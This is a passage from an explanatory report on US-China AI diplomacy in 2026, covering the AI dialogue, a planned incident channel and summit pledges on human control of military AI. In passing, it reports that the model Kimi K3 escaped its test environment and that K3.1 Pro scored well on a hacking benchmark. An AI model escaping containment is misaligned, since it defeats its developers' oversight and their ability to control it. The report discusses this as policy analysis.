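A commentary published on 1 October by the state-run site China Economic Net warned that technology barriers and mutual suspicion raise the cost of innovation and slow both countries' industries. It called on them to give up zero-sum thinking, compete in a healthy way and use their new dialogue to prevent misuse. It did not explain what either country should do if competition itself made developers careless, which is Amodei's main worry.

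The Chinese argument shows why China would distrust a slowdown designed by its competitor, but not that AI is safe enough to develop at full speed. A proposal with equal limits and mutual inspection would test whether Beijing objects to any slowdown or only to one on its competitor's terms.

Qian thinks Americans exaggerate how close China is to the United States in AI. She notes that DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025 and that Chinese developers are short of advanced chips. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. If she is right, the United States could slow down somewhat without losing its lead. K3.1 Pro's result suggests that the gap may be much smaller in hacking than in AI generally, though it comes from only one benchmark.

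Washington is not eager to slow down either. After meeting Xi in September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

### The dialogue with the United States

The Chinese and American governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Diplomats and White House staff led the talks, which did not continue under the next American president. Later in 2024, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. In mid-2026, Asia Society described this as the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI. Beijing announced a new dialogue after Trump's visit in May 2026, but Washington did not issue a matching statement at the time.

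Both governments confirmed the AI dialogue during Xi's state visit to the United States in September. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that they would exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, hold the next round in November and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and also expected a meeting by November.

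Neither the US nor China has publicly defined what counts as an incident for their planned AI incident channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy, expects one trigger to be an AI agent that breaks into websites in either country. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on a threshold. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

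Kimi K3's escape from its test environment would probably not have qualified under either definition, because K3 did not attack anyone. It would still have been a useful early warning. If a channel carried only reports of damage, each government would learn about a dangerous model only after the damage had happened.

The channel would be most valuable when one side suspected an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, asks how either government could assure the other that it had not deliberately placed an AI agent in the other's infrastructure. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes him calling a hotline "a step in the right direction". But a government that had ordered an attack could use the channel to call it an accident. The other side would want technical evidence, such as the agent's logs, which the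 developer might consider a trade secret.

On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. For that, China would need to send people who do such tests. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent set up the dialogue with Vice Premier He Lifeng. Both men work mainly on economic policy, and a lack of technical expertise had already hampered the Geneva talks.

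Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control" (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). The two leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for the wider relationship (Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026)). Trump told NBC that both favoured at least minimal limits on AI but, when asked, said they had not discussed what "minimal" meant (張, in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*).

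The most specific result came the next day, when Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This would go well beyond the Lima understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the claim is an American official's account of a conversation, and Xi's reported words about human control are much more general. "Involved" could mean anything from choosing each target to approving a plan that an AI system then carries out.

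In the same interview, Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" and said an American lead was the best defence against them. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The summit produced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, though China's account included a promise of more cooperation on AI.

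By early December, the two governments were not known to have held the November round of the dialogue as a separate meeting, and neither was known to have said who would answer a call on the incident channel.
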